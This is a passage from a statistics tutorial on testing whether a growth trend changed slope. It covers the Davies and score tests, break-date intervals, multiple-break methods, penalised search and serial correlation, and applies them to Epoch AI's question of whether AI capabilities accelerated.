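The Chow and Andrews tests usually let level and slope change together. If the question is only whether the slope changed, segmented regression is more direct. Muggeo (2008), which introduces the *segmented* package for the statistics program R, defines the method as fitting straight lines that connect at unknown points. With one such point, this is the broken line with τ estimated from the data, and the hypothesis of no break is d = 0.

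The search for τ raises the same problem as before, and the statistician Robert Davies found a correction that needs no simulation. The tester calculates the t-statistic for d at a series of candidate dates. M is the largest of these in absolute size, and V is the total amount by which the statistic moves up and down from each date to the next. In a long series, the two-sided p-value is then at most

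2·[Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)],

where Φ(−M) is the share of a standard bell curve below −M. The first term is the ordinary p-value, as if the date had been fixed beforehand. The second is the charge for searching. It grows with V, because a statistic that varies a lot between dates gave the tester more separate chances of a high value.

Suppose the t-statistics at ten candidate dates climb steadily from 0.6 to 2.6 and fall back to 0.7. Then M = 2.6 and V = 2.0 + 1.9 = 3.9. The ordinary p-value is 0.9%, but the corrected one is 6.2%, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. Because the formula gives an upper limit on the p-value, Muggeo's *davies.test {segmented}* describes the test as slightly conservative, meaning that it produces somewhat fewer false alarms than its nominal rate.

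Researchers in other fields use the Davies test routinely. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) applies it to the relation between stars' pulsation periods and their brightness. *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia* tests whether the disease's speed of spread changed, then fits a broken line to estimate the speed before and after. The fitting program improves an initial guess for the break date step by step and can get stuck on a poor date, so the researchers started it from seven dates and kept the best result. With only 17 points, it is easier to try every date.

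Muggeo's score test replaces the maximum with an average. It takes the bent term max(0, t − τ) for each candidate date, averages these terms into a single curve, and removes the best-fitting straight line from that curve. If hᵢ is what remains at point i, eᵢ is the miss of the single straight line through the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the statistic is

score = Σhᵢeᵢ / (σ·√Σhᵢ²).

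The score statistic is large when the residuals have the same shape as the averaged bend. Because the test does not pick a best date, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution, and the 5% cut-off is 1.96. According to R Documentation's *Testing for existence of one breakpoint*, simulations have shown that the score test is more powerful than the Davies test when there is one break, but it can be less powerful when there are several. The page also recommends estimating σ from the broken-line fit, because the fit without a break overstates the noise.

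The score test also responds to gradual acceleration, because an average of many sharp bends is a smooth curve. A significant result therefore does not show that growth changed suddenly.

D'Angelo (2025), in *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies*, measured how the score test performs in short series. Her simulations used a level jump in the middle of the series, not a slope change. For a jump as large as the standard deviation of the noise, with a 5% test:

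| Points in the series | False-positive rate, score test | Power, score test | Power, maximum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.1% | 40% | 34% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 56% | 52% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 81% | 77% |

Even with 20 points, the false-positive rate is about right, but the test misses most of the jumps. When the jump was half as large, power with 20 points was only 12%. The score test probably also looks more powerful here than it would with breaks elsewhere, because a break in the middle most closely resembles the averaged term. In a series as short as the ECI frontier, a non-significant result may therefore be due more to the small number of points than to a constant growth rate.

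### How precisely a break can be dated

Segmented-regression programs print a break date with a confidence interval whether or not there was a break. They calculate the interval by assuming that one break occurred, so it gives the range of dates that fit the data but does not test whether there was a break.

The standard method for calculating a confidence interval for the break date comes from Jushan Bai's 1997 work. For a level jump of size δ in a series without a trend, the interval is the estimated date plus or minus c·(σ/δ)² observations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Hansen gives c as 7.7 for a 90% interval and 11.0 for a 95% one. The 95% interval therefore extends 11 observations in each direction if the jump is as large as σ, and about three if it is twice as large. The formula does not include the length of the series because only points near the jump help to date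 it. Points farther away help to estimate its size.

A slope change is harder to date because the old and new trend lines start from the same point and separate slowly. If growth rises from 8 points a year to 16, the series is only 0.7 points above its old path after one month and 2 points after three. With a noise level of 3 points, the models released in those months barely help to choose between dates. Later points help because they show where the two lines cross. Casini and Perron report that the approximation behind Bai's formula works poorly for a change in a linear trend, and that a calculation that treats the size of the slope change as fixed works better.

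Such a calculation is short in the simplest case, with n evenly spaced points over L years, a break in the middle and independent errors. The standard errors of the slope change and of the break date are then approximately

SE(d) = 13.9·σ/(L·√n)

SE(τ) = 4·σ/(d·√n).

With 17 models over four years, a noise level of 3 points and a slope change of 8 points a year, SE(d) is 2.5 and the t-statistic is 3.2. That is strong evidence that growth sped up, even after most corrections for searching over break dates. SE(τ) is 0.36 years, so the 95% interval for the break date extends about nine months in each direction, which may be too wide to identify the year of the change.

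This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Combining the two formulas gives

SE(τ) = 0.29·L/t,

where t is the t-statistic for the slope change. The noise and the number of points affect the date only through t. In a four-year series, dating the break to within three months either way requires a t-statistic of about 9, although 2 or 3 is enough to establish that there was a break.

This limits what anyone can infer about causes. Epoch AI's estimated break in the ECI, 8 April 2024, is five months before the release of the first reasoning models. An interval of nine months on either side would include that release and several other plausible causes, so the earlier date of the estimated break would not be evidence against reasoning models as the explanation.

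Even Bai's intervals tend to be too narrow when the break is small. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative in 2007 that contains the true date more reliably but can be extremely wide. Hansen compares the two methods at the 90% level for US output:

| Suspected break | Estimated date | Bai interval | Elliott-Müller interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting equation | late 1980 | spring 1979 to spring 1982 | spring 1981 to spring 2011 |
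| Size of fluctuations | summer 1983 | spring 1983 to late 1983 | late 1980 to late 1993 |

For the forecasting equation, the second interval runs almost to the end of the data and doesn't contain the estimated date. Hansen is not sure whether the Elliott-Müller intervals are too wide, and recommends calculating both.

He also recommends plotting the sum of squared errors against the candidate break date. For the size of fluctuations, the plot has a sharp V shape, as expected from a single strong break. For the forecasting equation, it has no clear minimum, which is consistent with a weak break or none. With a joined broken line, the same plot gives a rough 95% confidence interval. In a series of 17 points, the interval includes every date whose sum of squares is less than about 1.36 times the minimum. These dates need not be adjacent, and if the plot has two separate low stretches, the data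 support two different periods in which growth could have changed.

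## Choosing the number of breaks, or a curve instead

A growth rate can change more than once, so an analyst may want to allow for several breaks. But every extra break improves the fit, even in a series that grew steadily, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Growth may also have sped up a little every month, with no break.

### Finding the best dates for several breaks

In *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1995; final version 1998), Bai and Perron developed the standard method for estimating several breaks at unknown dates. The analyst fits a separate line to each segment and chooses the break dates that minimize the sum of squared residuals.

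Each segment needs a minimum length, because otherwise the search could cut the series into pairs of points and fit each pair perfectly. The theory behind the tests sets this minimum as a share of the series. Bai and Perron used 5% for their tables, which is less than one point in a series of 17 models. A 15% minimum gives each segment at least three points.

Trying every combination of dates soon becomes impractical in a long series. Dynamic programming finds the same answer with much less work:

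1. Fit a line to every permitted stretch of the series and store its sum of squared misses.
2. For each point t, find the best way to split the data up to t with one break.
3. For two breaks, try each possible date s for the last one. Add the best one-break result up to s to the stored sum for the stretch from s to t, and keep the smallest total.
4. Continue in the same way for three or more breaks.

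This works because, wherever the last segment starts, the segments before it must be the best split of the earlier points. Bai and Perron (2003) show in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* that the number of line fits grows at most with the square of the series' length, however many breaks there are. For 1,460 daily values, that means about a million line fits, compared with roughly 55 trillion ways to place five breaks. A series of 20 record-setting models doesn't need the shortcut, since there are only 78 ways to place two breaks with at least three points per segment.

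The shortcut doesn't work for lines that have to join, because the last line's starting height then depends on the earlier segments. Estima, which makes the statistics program RATS, warns that the Bai-Perron method cannot fit a trend whose growth rate changes without a jump in level. For a short series, the analyst can instead fit a line with two bends for each possible pair of dates.

### Testing for more than one break

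Let S be the sum of squared misses around a single line and Sₖ the smallest sum with k breaks. For straight lines, the statistic for k breaks against none is

Wₖ = [(S − Sₖ)/k] / [Sₖ/(n − 2(k + 1))].

With k = 1, this is the largest Wald statistic from the one-break search. In the earlier example with 20 points, S was 60 and one break reduced it to 36, so W₁ = 10.67. If a second break reduces S to 27, then W₂ = (33/2)/(27/14) = 8.56. The average reduction in S per break is smaller, so the second break weakens the case against steady growth.

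An analyst rarely knows in advance how many breaks to test for. The double maximum test takes the largest Wₖ across all numbers of breaks up to a limit, usually five, and compares it with a cut-off that allows for searching over the number of breaks. A second version weights the statistics so that each number of breaks has the same p-value when considered alone.

The sequential test checks whether a series with m breaks has one more. It keeps the m estimated dates fixed and searches each of the m + 1 segments for a further break. The test statistic is the largest improvement in fit divided by the noise variance. In the example, the noise variance around three lines is 27/14 = 1.93, so the statistic for the second break is 9/1.93 = 4.7. That is far below 11.72, Andrews' 5% cut-off for a single search over the middle 70% of dates. The correct cut-off here is even higher, because searching two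 segments gives two chances of a false positive. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each search can have a rate of only 2.5%, or 1.7% when there are three segments.

In simulations that Casini and Perron describe, the sequential test found the right number of breaks more reliably than information criteria, which score each model on its fit and penalize complexity. But the sequential test sometimes stops too early. Casini and Perron recommend first using the double maximum test to decide whether there are any breaks and, if there are, using the sequential test to count them.

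Testing for breaks one at a time can miss a temporary speed-up, because the first test may find nothing and end the sequence. Suppose a series grows by 8 points a year for three years, by 16 for three years and by 8 again for three years. With no noise and closely spaced points, the best-fitting line with one bend has it at about year 2 or year 7, although growth changed at years 3 and 6. That bend reduces the sum of squared errors around a straight line by only 23%, whereas two bends reduce it to zero.

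The example also shows a problem with finding breaks one at a time. Bai and Perron showed that when a series jumps between constant levels, a search for one break converges to one of the true dates as data accumulate, so the analyst can split the series there and search again. Casini and Perron report a 2017 proof by Yang that this result fails for linear trends, so an analyst studying growth rates should estimate all the dates together.

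The sequential test's original cut-offs, like those in Andrews' table, do not cover trend lines. Bai extended the test to trends in 1999, but simulating the cut-offs, as in Hansen's bootstrap, is safer for a short series.

### Charging for each extra break

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the series of tests with one score per fit:

BIC = n·log(S/n) + p·log n.

S is now the sum of squared misses of whichever fit is being scored, p is the number of coefficients and break dates, and the logarithms are natural. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with each extra quantity, and the analyst chooses the fit with the lowest total. Jian Liu, Shiying Wu and James Zidek proposed a stricter version in 1997, known as LWZ:

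LWZ = n·log(S/(n − p)) + 0.299·p·(log n)^2.1.

In the 20-point example, each extra break adds two coefficients and a date:

| Breaks | Squared misses | p | BIC | LWZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 36 | 5 | 26.7 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 | 30.0 | 40.2 |

BIC is lowest with one break. The second break reduces the squared misses by a quarter, but with 20 points an extra break has to reduce them by at least 36% to lower BIC. LWZ is lowest with no breaks. Its penalty per coefficient is almost the same as BIC's when n is 20, but it is stricter at this length because it divides the squared misses by n − p, which penalises fits that have many coefficients relative to the number of points.

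BIC does not have a fixed false-positive rate. In this example, it selects one break over none whenever the Wald statistic exceeds 9.1, which is below even the 10% cut-off of 10.0 in Andrews' table. A joined line with one bend has fewer parameters, and the theory behind the Davies test gives approximate false-positive rates for it. With independent noise and a search over the middle 70% of dates, BIC adds a bend to about 10% of steady series with 20 points, 6% of those with 30 and 1% of those with 100. For the short series common in AI, a break selected by BIC is therefore weaker evidence than a test result significant at the 5% level.

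### How many segments 15 to 30 points can carry

A minimum of three points per segment would allow five segments in a series of 15 points. That is far too many, because a growth rate estimated from three points is mostly noise. For a series of fixed length, the standard error of a slope rises as the 1.5 power of the number of segments, because each segment covers less time and has fewer points.

The next table assumes four years of evenly spaced data, independent noise of 3 points, and segments of equal length, each fitted with its own line. The t-statistics are for a true slope change of 8 points a year between neighbouring segments.

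| Segments | Standard error, 15 points | t, 15 points | Standard error, 30 points | t, 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |

With 15 to 20 observations, two segments are the practical limit. Thirty observations can support three if the growth rate changes by much more than 8 points a year. A change of 8 points a year would give a t-statistic of 2.3, which would not be significant after correcting for the search over break dates. A claim of three or four phases in the ECI frontier needs evidence from outside the series.

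### Penalised search

Changepoint programs from statistics and computer science usually apply the same idea in a single minimisation. They choose the number and dates of the changes together, to minimise the total misfit of all segments plus a fixed penalty β (beta) for each changepoint. Killick and colleagues introduced PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), a fast way to find the exact minimum, in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011).

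The algorithm works through the series from left to right. Let F(v) be the lowest total for the first v points. Then

F(v) = min over u < v of [F(u) + cost(u + 1 to v) + β],

where u is the last point before the most recent change. PELT saves time by dropping hopeless values of u. In the form given by *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016), if F(u) + cost(u + 1 to v) is already at least F(v), then u can never again be the best place for the latest change, however the series continues. When changes keep occurring as the series grows, this pruning makes the computing time roughly proportional to the number of points. That matters for DNA sequences, one of the applications listed in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018), but not for 20 AI models.

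The choice of β, which the user has to make beforehand, matters for a short series. If fit is measured by the sum of squared residuals divided by the noise variance, a changepoint is added only when it lowers that measure by more than β, so the penalty acts as a cut-off. With 20 points and separate lines before and after the break, BIC's penalty corresponds to a β of 3·log 20 = 9.0. If the noise variance is known, a reduction that large arises by chance in only 1.1% of steady series at any one fixed date, but in more than 10% after a search over the middle 70% of dates. Lowering that rate to 5% requires a β of about 11.7, according to Andrews' table for long series.

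A better way to set the penalty β is to simulate several thousand steady series with the real release dates and realistic noise, then raise β until the program finds a change in only 5% of them. The user can also repeat the search over a range of penalties and treat any break that appears only within a narrow range as weak.

To detect a changed growth rate, the cost for each segment should also be the squared misses around a line. Many changepoint programs look for changes in the average by default, and the average of a steadily rising series keeps changing. For example, if 17 points rise by 8 a year for four years, with noise of 3, splitting them into two flat segments lowers the cost by about 136. Any ordinary penalty would then let the program report a change even though growth was steady.

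### When smooth acceleration looks like a break

All these methods fit straight lines, so they represent any other shape as a series of breaks. The quadratic y = a + b·t + c·t² with c > 0 accelerates smoothly, but with enough data, a test of one line against two will reject the single line. A significant result therefore rejects steady growth but does not establish that a break occurred.

A single bend and a quadratic curve are very hard to tell apart by their fit. If the points are evenly spaced and the truth is a quadratic curve, adding one bend in the middle removes 15/16, or 94%, of the squared error left by a straight line. A quadratic curve removes the same share when the truth is a bend in the middle. Only the remaining sixteenth separates the two shapes, so the difference between them, in standard errors, is a quarter of the t-statistic for the slope change.

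In the earlier example with 17 models over four years, that t-statistic was 3.2, so the bend and the curve are only 0.8 standard errors apart. A difference of two standard errors requires a t-statistic of 8. At the same rate of releases, that would take more than seven years of data with the break in the middle.

Comparing forecasts can distinguish a bent line from a curve sooner than comparing their fit to past data. Suppose growth rose from 8 to 16 points a year at the midpoint, and an analyst fits a quadratic to the noise-free series. The curve is 1 point above the bent line at the end of the data, 3.2 points above it six months later, and 6.4 points above it after a year. However, the six-month gap is still only about the size of the noise in one model's score.

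### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, used prediction this way. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures, using the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested which curve best predicted the results of models not yet released.

| Curve | Formula or description | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | constant |
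| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | may differ between the two, as may the level |
| Piecewise line | a line with or without a bend, chosen by BIC | may change at a break date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·log t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises at a pace set by p |
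| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI validated the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the later scores, then added the next observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. The first windows ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2, late enough for each curve to have at least four or five points.

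At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. This error weights large misses more heavily than small ones. Epoch AI had chosen the six-month figure as its main measure beforehand, which kept it from picking the horizon with the most striking result. For the series with one point per model, it averaged the errors both by release and by day, so that months with many releases would not dominate.

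Epoch AI ranked the curves by their six-month errors, separately for each measure and each way of preparing the data. To test how fragile each ranking was, it removed one observation at a time, or one continuous tenth of a daily series, and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these repetitions. With 20 or fewer models in the data, a curve can therefore join the set by beating the winner after a single removal.

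The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models start from a higher level than non-reasoning models and improve roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves with a rising growth rate also performed well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single line did best.

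These results are strong evidence that progress on the three measures is faster than a single line from 2023 would imply, but weaker evidence for a break. The reasoning split sorts models by type instead of by date, so its two lines can continue side by side, unlike the lines before and after a break in a single series. If the split is correct, the record rises faster because reasoning models hold it. That may also explain why the joined line in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* bends before the first reasoning models came out, since a line without a term for a jump starts climbing early to fit one.

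The split also had an advantage over the other curves because whoever supplied the labels already knew that reasoning models had mattered. Nobody could have drawn its second line before December 2024, because a line needs at least two points and o1, the second record-setting reasoning model in the ECI data on Epoch AI's later trend page, came out that month. That left about sixteen months before the April 2026 report in which to test the second line, or fewer than three non-overlapping six-month periods. The expanding window gives many more prediction errors than that, but they share most of their data.

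Epoch AI calls its ranking method an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. Removing one model at a time shows whether the result depends on that model, but not how often a different set of random errors would have changed which curve won, so the 5% threshold is not a false-positive rate. A simulation could estimate that rate by generating many series from a single line, running the whole comparison on each, and counting how often another curve wins.

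Epoch AI also cautions that its WeirdML V2 series, which covers roughly two and a half years, is too short to give much power. With the same noise and release rate as in the 17-model example, a slope change of 8 points a year would give a t-statistic of about 1.5 instead of 3.2, so a test could easily miss a real doubling of the growth rate. Epoch AI suggests that the result may also reflect the test conditions, because WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions.

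The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Agreement among the three measures does little to settle this, because they share the same bias. The comparison also cannot isolate reasoning as the cause, because developers began using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning in training within the same few months.

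None of the eight candidates levels off smoothly, so the comparison could not have favoured an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to METR's data and concluded that its inflection point, after which the yearly gains shrink, had already passed. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier. Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, in which base and reasoning capabilities improve at separate rates. Like Epoch AI's winning curve, it treats reasoning separately, but they derive from it an inflection point in the near future. Two models that fit the past similarly can thus give opposite forecasts, depending on whether the reasoning component keeps rising in a straight line.

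## How false breaks arise and how to guard against them

A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% has that rate only if the errors around the trend are independent or the tester has corrected for their dependence. The tester must also have run one test on one series, instead of picking the most striking of several results.

### Errors that resemble their neighbours

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the values, b = Σwₜyₜ, in which each point's weight is proportional to its distance in time from the middle of the series. Suppose the errors have variance σ², and their correlation is r between neighbours, r² between points two steps apart, r³ at three steps, and so on. Then

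Var(b) = σ²·(Σwₜ² + 2r·Σwₜwₜ₊₁ + 2r²·Σwₜwₜ₊₂ + …).

In a long series, neighbouring weights are almost equal, so each of these sums is close to Σwₜ². This gives

Var(b) ≈ σ²·Σwₜ²·(1 + 2r + 2r² + …) = σ²·Σwₜ²·(1 + r)/(1 − r).

The usual formula stops at σ²·Σwₜ², so it understates the variance by the factor (1 + r)/(1 − r). The same factor applies to an estimated slope change, whose weights also vary gradually. In a long series with a break date fixed beforehand, the consequences are:

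| r | True variance divided by usual estimate | False-positive rate of a nominal 5% test | Cut-off for t that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% | 3.39 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% | 5.88 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% | 8.54 |

If r is 0.99 from one day to the next, the factor is 199, so 1,460 daily values carry about as much information about the slope as seven independent ones.

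In a short series, the usual formula still understates the variance of a slope, by a factor of about 8 with 20 points and r = 0.8. The true variance is only about 4 times σ²·Σwₜ², because the series is too short for the distant correlations to add up. But the fitted line also follows the long swings in the errors, so the estimate of σ² from the residuals is only about half the true value.

In the earlier example with 17 models over four years, the slope change had a t-statistic of 3.2. With a date fixed beforehand, that is significant at the 5% level only if r is below about 0.45. If the tester searched for the date, a formula in Doornik's *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (2022) gives a cut-off of about 2.7 for a single bend in a series of 100 points. With that cut-off, r has to be below about 0.2. An estimate of r from 17 points has a standard error of roughly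 0.24, so the data can't show whether the true r is below either limit. It is therefore useful to publish the largest r at which a claimed break would still be significant.

### Breaks in a random walk

The problem is worst at r = 1, when the series has a stochastic trend. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) found in simulations that the usual least-squares estimate of a break date can place a break near the middle of a random walk that has none. *A Note on Spurious Break* (Bai, 1998) proved this mathematically.

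A short calculation for a jump in level shows why the middle attracts the estimate. Let λ be the share of the n points before the candidate date, and let D be the difference between the averages after and before it. Allowing for a jump at that date reduces the sum of squared misses by

n·λ(1 − λ)·D².

With independent errors of variance σ², the average value of D² is σ²/(n·λ(1 − λ)). The expected reduction is then σ² at every date, so no date is favored. In a long random walk whose shocks have variance σ², the average value of D² is n·σ²/3 wherever the split falls, because the two averages drift apart as the series wanders. The expected reduction becomes n²·σ²·λ(1 − λ)/3, which is largest at λ = ½. Fitting a jump at this midpoint removes, on average, half of the squared deviations from a single average, even though the series contains no jump.

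A similar calculation for a random walk with drift shows that adding one bend at the middle of a fitted straight line removes about three-eighths of the sum of squared errors. The t-statistic for the bend is then 3.2 with 20 points and 7.6 with 100. More data therefore make the false evidence for a break look stronger, although they usually help expose a chance result.

The remedy for a known random walk is to analyse the rises from one period to the next instead of the levels. A slope change then becomes a jump in the average rise, and the errors are independent again. The price is high. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s points a year and the possible break is in the middle of L years, the standard error of the slope change is

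2s/√L.

The number of models doesn't appear in this formula, so more frequent releases don't help. With s = 4, four years of data give a standard error of 4 points a year, and a real slope change of 8 points has an expected t-statistic of only 2. Detecting that change with 80% probability at the 5% level would take almost eight years of data.

### When a real break passes for a random walk

Pierre Perron described the opposite error in 1989. Economists had concluded that US output and many related series were random walks, because standard tests could not reject that hypothesis. Perron argued that the tests had led them to mistake a few real breaks, such as the crash of 1929 and the slowdown after the 1973 oil shock, for a continual succession of permanent shocks.

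Fitting a single straight line to data with a real break leaves long runs of residuals on the same side of the line, which can be mistaken for correlated errors. For example, suppose 17 evenly spaced observations cover four years, with growth rising from 8 to 16 points a year at the midpoint and no noise. The residuals from a single line start at almost +4 points, fall to about −4 in the middle and climb back to almost +4. The estimated correlation between successive residuals is 0.9, and it is still about 0.3 after adding independent noise of 3 points. A tester who treats 0.3 as the true correlation of the errors will multiply the variance by 1.9 and reduce the t-statistic from 3.2 to about 2.3, which wrongly weakens the evidence for the break. Estimating the correlation from a fit that includes the break avoids this, but that fit also absorbs some genuine correlation, so the estimate tends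 to be too low.

Perron treated the dates of the crash and the oil shock as known. *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* examines whether output still shows a break when the date is treated as unknown.

Testing for a random walk first, and then choosing the break test to match, is unreliable. The standard Dickey-Fuller test checks whether deviations from trend tend to shrink, and it can wrongly indicate a random walk when the series has temporary errors around a broken trend. Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999), in *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, describe the reverse mistake, in which a random walk with a real break looks like a series with temporary errors. They show that allowing for a break at the wrong date, or for only one of two breaks, causes this mistake in some cases where ignoring breaks would not.

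### Trying several series and reporting one

An analyst who runs four independent tests at the 5% level on series without a break has an 18.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one "significant" result. With ten tests, the chance is 40%. The tests may differ in the capability measure, start date, companies included or curve shape. An analyst who reports only the positive result may sincerely believe it is the best version of the analysis.

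Testing the 24 versions of one series in the earlier example would give a 71% chance of at least one false positive if the versions were independent. They overlap, so the chance is lower. Choosing the direction of the test after seeing the data also raises the false-positive rate. A one-sided test for faster growth at the 5% level uses a cut-off of 1.64 instead of the two-sided 1.96. If the analyst would have tested for a slowdown had the chart bent the other way, the actual false-positive rate is 10%.

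The start date needs particular care because it sets the earlier growth rate used for comparison. A series that begins during a plateau will show an acceleration when the plateau ends. If the claim concerns a more recent change, the test should start after the plateau or allow for the break at its end.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With four tests, each needs a p-value below 1.25%. If the break date is fixed beforehand and the expected t-statistic is 3.2, this reduces the power of each test from about 89% to 76%. Holm's version recovers some of the lost power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/4, the next with 5%/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

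Both corrections are too strict when the series overlap heavily. A simulation can allow for the overlap. The tester repeatedly generates artificial models without a break, builds every version of the series from them, and records the most significant result. The real result then has to be more significant than 95% of the recorded results. This works only if the tester lists all the versions, including those dropped.

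### What the corrections cost

Robust standard errors are the most common remedy for serial correlation. To compute them, a program estimates the correlation of the residuals at lags of one step, two steps and so on, gives longer lags less weight, and uses the weighted sum to enlarge the variance. This works well in a long series if the correlation fades quickly.

In a short series, the estimated correlations are too low because the fitted line absorbs some of the swings. For residuals around a straight line, the bias in r is about −(2 + 4r)/n. With 20 points and a true r of 0.5, the average estimate is 0.3, so the correction multiplies the variance by 1.9 instead of 3. A nominal 5% test would still reject about 12% of the time when there is no break. Doornik also warns that a fully robust version of the variance estimate fails when the explanatory variables include a trend, so he corrects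 only the estimate of the noise variance.

Hansen's bootstrap can allow for serial correlation if the tester replaces its independent noise with errors that have a correlation of r between neighbours. The result is reliable only if r is accurate, so with 20 points it is safer to run the simulation for several values, such as 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, than to trust one estimate.

Two tests from 2009 don't require the user to decide whether shocks are temporary or permanent. One of them, from Perron and Yabu (2009), *Testing for shifts in trend with an integrated or stationary noise component*, first estimates α, the share of each deviation that carries over to the next period. It then subtracts α times the previous value from each value, does the same to the trend terms, and tests for a break in what remains. If the estimate of α, after a correction for its downward bias, exceeds 1 − 1/√n, where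 n is the number of observations, the test sets it to exactly 1 and so treats the series as a random walk. When the break date is unknown, the test combines the statistics for all dates with the Exp average of Andrews and Ploberger, which gives nearly the same false-positive rate for both kinds of shock.

Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor (2009), in *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis*, instead take a weighted average of two statistics, one suited to temporary shocks and one to permanent shocks. The weight depends on how much the series looks like a random walk. When the break date is unknown, they use the largest value of each statistic over all the dates that trimming allows.

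Doornik compared these approaches on artificial series of 100 points with no break. He used a 2010 version of the Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor test, and added a test of his own that takes the larger of two statistics, one from the levels and one from the period-to-period rises. These are the false-positive rates of nominal 5% tests for a bend at an unknown date:

| r | No correction | Robust errors | Perron-Yabu | Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor | Doornik |
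|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 23% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 98% | 47% | 8.6% | 17.5% | 11.4% |

Robust standard errors remove most of the problem at r = 0.5 but leave a false-positive rate of almost one in two for a random walk. The Perron-Yabu test stays closest to 5% in that case. The Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor test very rarely finds false breaks when the errors are independent but finds too many when they are permanent. When Doornik made the shocks correlated, the rates for permanent shocks rose to 12% for Perron-Yabu and 24% for Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor, so "valid under either kind of noise" describes how the tests behave in large samples.

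The loss of power depends on the noise. With independent errors, the Perron-Yabu test detected 76% of bends when Doornik set the change in growth per period to 0.04 times the standard deviation of the noise. With permanent shocks, it detected only 38%, even though he made the bend more than twelve times as large relative to the shocks. The actual false-positive rates were similar, at 6.5% with independent errors and 4% with permanent shocks. Doornik also compared the Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor test with his own at nearly equal false-positive rates. With independent errors, the Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor test detected 27% of the bends, while his detected 47%. With permanent shocks, both detected 53%.

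He also ran series of 60 points, with a bend that raised growth per period by half the standard deviation of the shocks:

| r | Perron-Yabu | Harvey-Leybourne-Taylor | Doornik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 90% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 58% | 37% |
| 1 | 46% | 57% | 43% |

By the end of such a series, the bend has lifted the trend 15 standard deviations above its old path. In the ECI example, doubling the growth rate from 8 to 16 points a year lifts the trend by 16 points in two years, only about five times the noise. Even 60 observations are three and a half times as many as the ECI frontier has. At n = 20, the Perron-Yabu rule treats the errors as a random walk whenever the corrected α is above 0.78, so errors with strong but temporary correlation would often get the more demanding treatment. Anyone with so few observations should simulate the false-positive rate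 and power of their chosen test, using their own release dates.

### Has global warming accelerated?

Climate scientists, who have longer series and better-understood noise than AI researchers, have also argued over whether a slope recently changed. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) examined four records of global surface temperature up to 2023. They fitted joined straight lines to each record, allowing for serial correlation, and found one change in slope between 1967 and 1973 and none after that.

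When Beaulieu and colleagues assumed independent errors and let the fitted lines jump, one of the temperature records, HadCRUT, seemed to break in about 2000 and again in 2012. But the residuals were strongly correlated, which invalidates that fit. The correlation has been much weaker since 1970, with an estimated autocorrelation (r) of only 0.09, which widens the standard error by about 9%. Serial correlation therefore explains the false breaks in the full record, but not why the team found no significant acceleration after 1970.

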